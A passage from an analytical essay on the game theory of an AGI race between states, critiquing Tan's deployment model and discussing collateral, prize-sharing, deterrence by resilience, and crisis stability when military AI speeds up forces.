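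Suppose instead that the rival deploys with some probability if the state waits, and otherwise neither deploys. With π at 0.5 and *I* at 10, the prize needed to justify deployment is:

| Chance that the rival deploys | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (as in the nuclear case) | 120 | 1,020 |
| 50% | 70 | 520 |
| 90% | 30 | 120 |
| 100% (as in Tan's race) | 20 | 20 |

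The size of the catastrophe matters again if the rival is not certain to deploy. With a prize of 60, a state deploys if it thinks the rival is more than 60 per cent likely to do so. If the catastrophe would cost 1,000 instead of 100, the state deploys only if it puts that likelihood above 96 per cent. A greater shared danger then makes restraint easier, which is the opposite of Tan's conclusion. This is a trust dilemma, and Tan describes the outcome in which each side already expects the other to deploy.

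Other models also allow for restraint. Tan reports that a 2025 study for RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that cooperation is stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of getting AGI first. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) finds that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

Tan's assumption may still be reasonable in the last days of a race, if a government has good evidence that its rival is about to deploy. It is much less reasonable years earlier, when each side can still influence what the other does. Successful sabotage would also make the assumption false. The 50 per cent row of the table would apply to a state that could stop its rival's deployment half the time, before counting the cost and risk of the sabotage.

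Differences in safety can make matters worse. If a government thinks its system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, then by Tan's equations it should deploy even if the prize is worth nothing. Tan calls this the "Saviour's Trap". Each government could believe it is the more careful one, and a greater fear of catastrophe would then make both hurry.

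Tan proposes two main remedies. Whoever deploys first would have to post collateral, and would forfeit it if an independent body had not certified the system as safe. The winner would also share the prize with the loser. In the example, the first state would wait as long as is best for both only if the loser received about 45 per cent of the prize. But a winner with a decisive advantage would have no reason to hand over that share afterwards, so the promise has the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe. Sharing would work better if the states did it before anyone won, for example by building the system together. Collateral also needs an authority that can hold a government's money and refuse to return it, and Tan accepts that no state could post enough to cover a global catastrophe.

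### Deterrence without a deadline

In a contest for relative power, a state does not have to choose a last moment to attack. A nuclear power with submarines at sea can retaliate on any day, whatever its rival has just invented, and it doesn't need to know how close the rival is to some goal. Its other forces can also deter continuously, by denial. If a rival's new drones weaken its air defences, it can add decoys and jammers the next year. If it makes a mistake, it loses some of its power but has time to correct the mistake.

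Mueller lists three ways to discourage attacks on AI projects. A state can protect or hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something that makes peace more attractive, such as openness or shared technology. Two recent proposals concentrate on protection and on making peace more attractive. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the systems that AI depends on more resilient, so that an attack achieves less and American progress can continue. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

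These proposals conflict with MAIM over protection. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state that hardens its AI projects too much may appear to be making a bid for dominance. They are right to worry if there is a finish line, because the rival would lose its last chance to stop the project once the hardening was complete, and might attack before then. Without a finish line, protected data centres make an attack less tempting. Measures that help nuclear forces survive are safer under either model, since they reduce what a state could lose by waiting without making its rival easier to disarm.

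### Crises between faster forces

Deterrence can still fail in a contest if a crisis gives one side a reason to attack before the other does. *Crisis stability* means that neither side has such a reason. Suppose a state would lose 60 units in a war that it started and 100 in a war that its rival started. It does better to strike first if it thinks the rival is more than 60 per cent likely to attack. If its forces would survive a surprise attack, it might still lose 95 by starting the war, so it would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that the rival would attack. If AI could blind the rival's sensors and reduce the state's loss from striking first to 30, it would do better to strike first whenever it thought an attack was more than 30 per cent likely.

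Rendall and colleagues expect military AI to make crises harder to manage. Faster automated forces would leave leaders less time to decide. Secret cyberattacks might disable one side's weapons without its knowledge, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. A government falling behind might let software decide whether to launch its nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

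Software could also misread an opponent. Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy, who argues that an AI programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Those officials also had time to think, and President Kennedy and his advisers took almost a week to choose their response after learning of the missiles.

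Kreps is more optimistic, suggesting that advanced AI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. But AI could also leave leaders less time to think if it speeds up weapons more than analysis. Suppose leaders have 20 minutes to respond to a warning and need ten of them to check it. If AI cuts the check to one minute, they have 19 minutes to think instead of ten. If the weapons also arrive 15 minutes sooner, they have only four. A government whose nuclear forces can survive an attack does not have to decide within those minutes, unless it has let software respond on its behalf.
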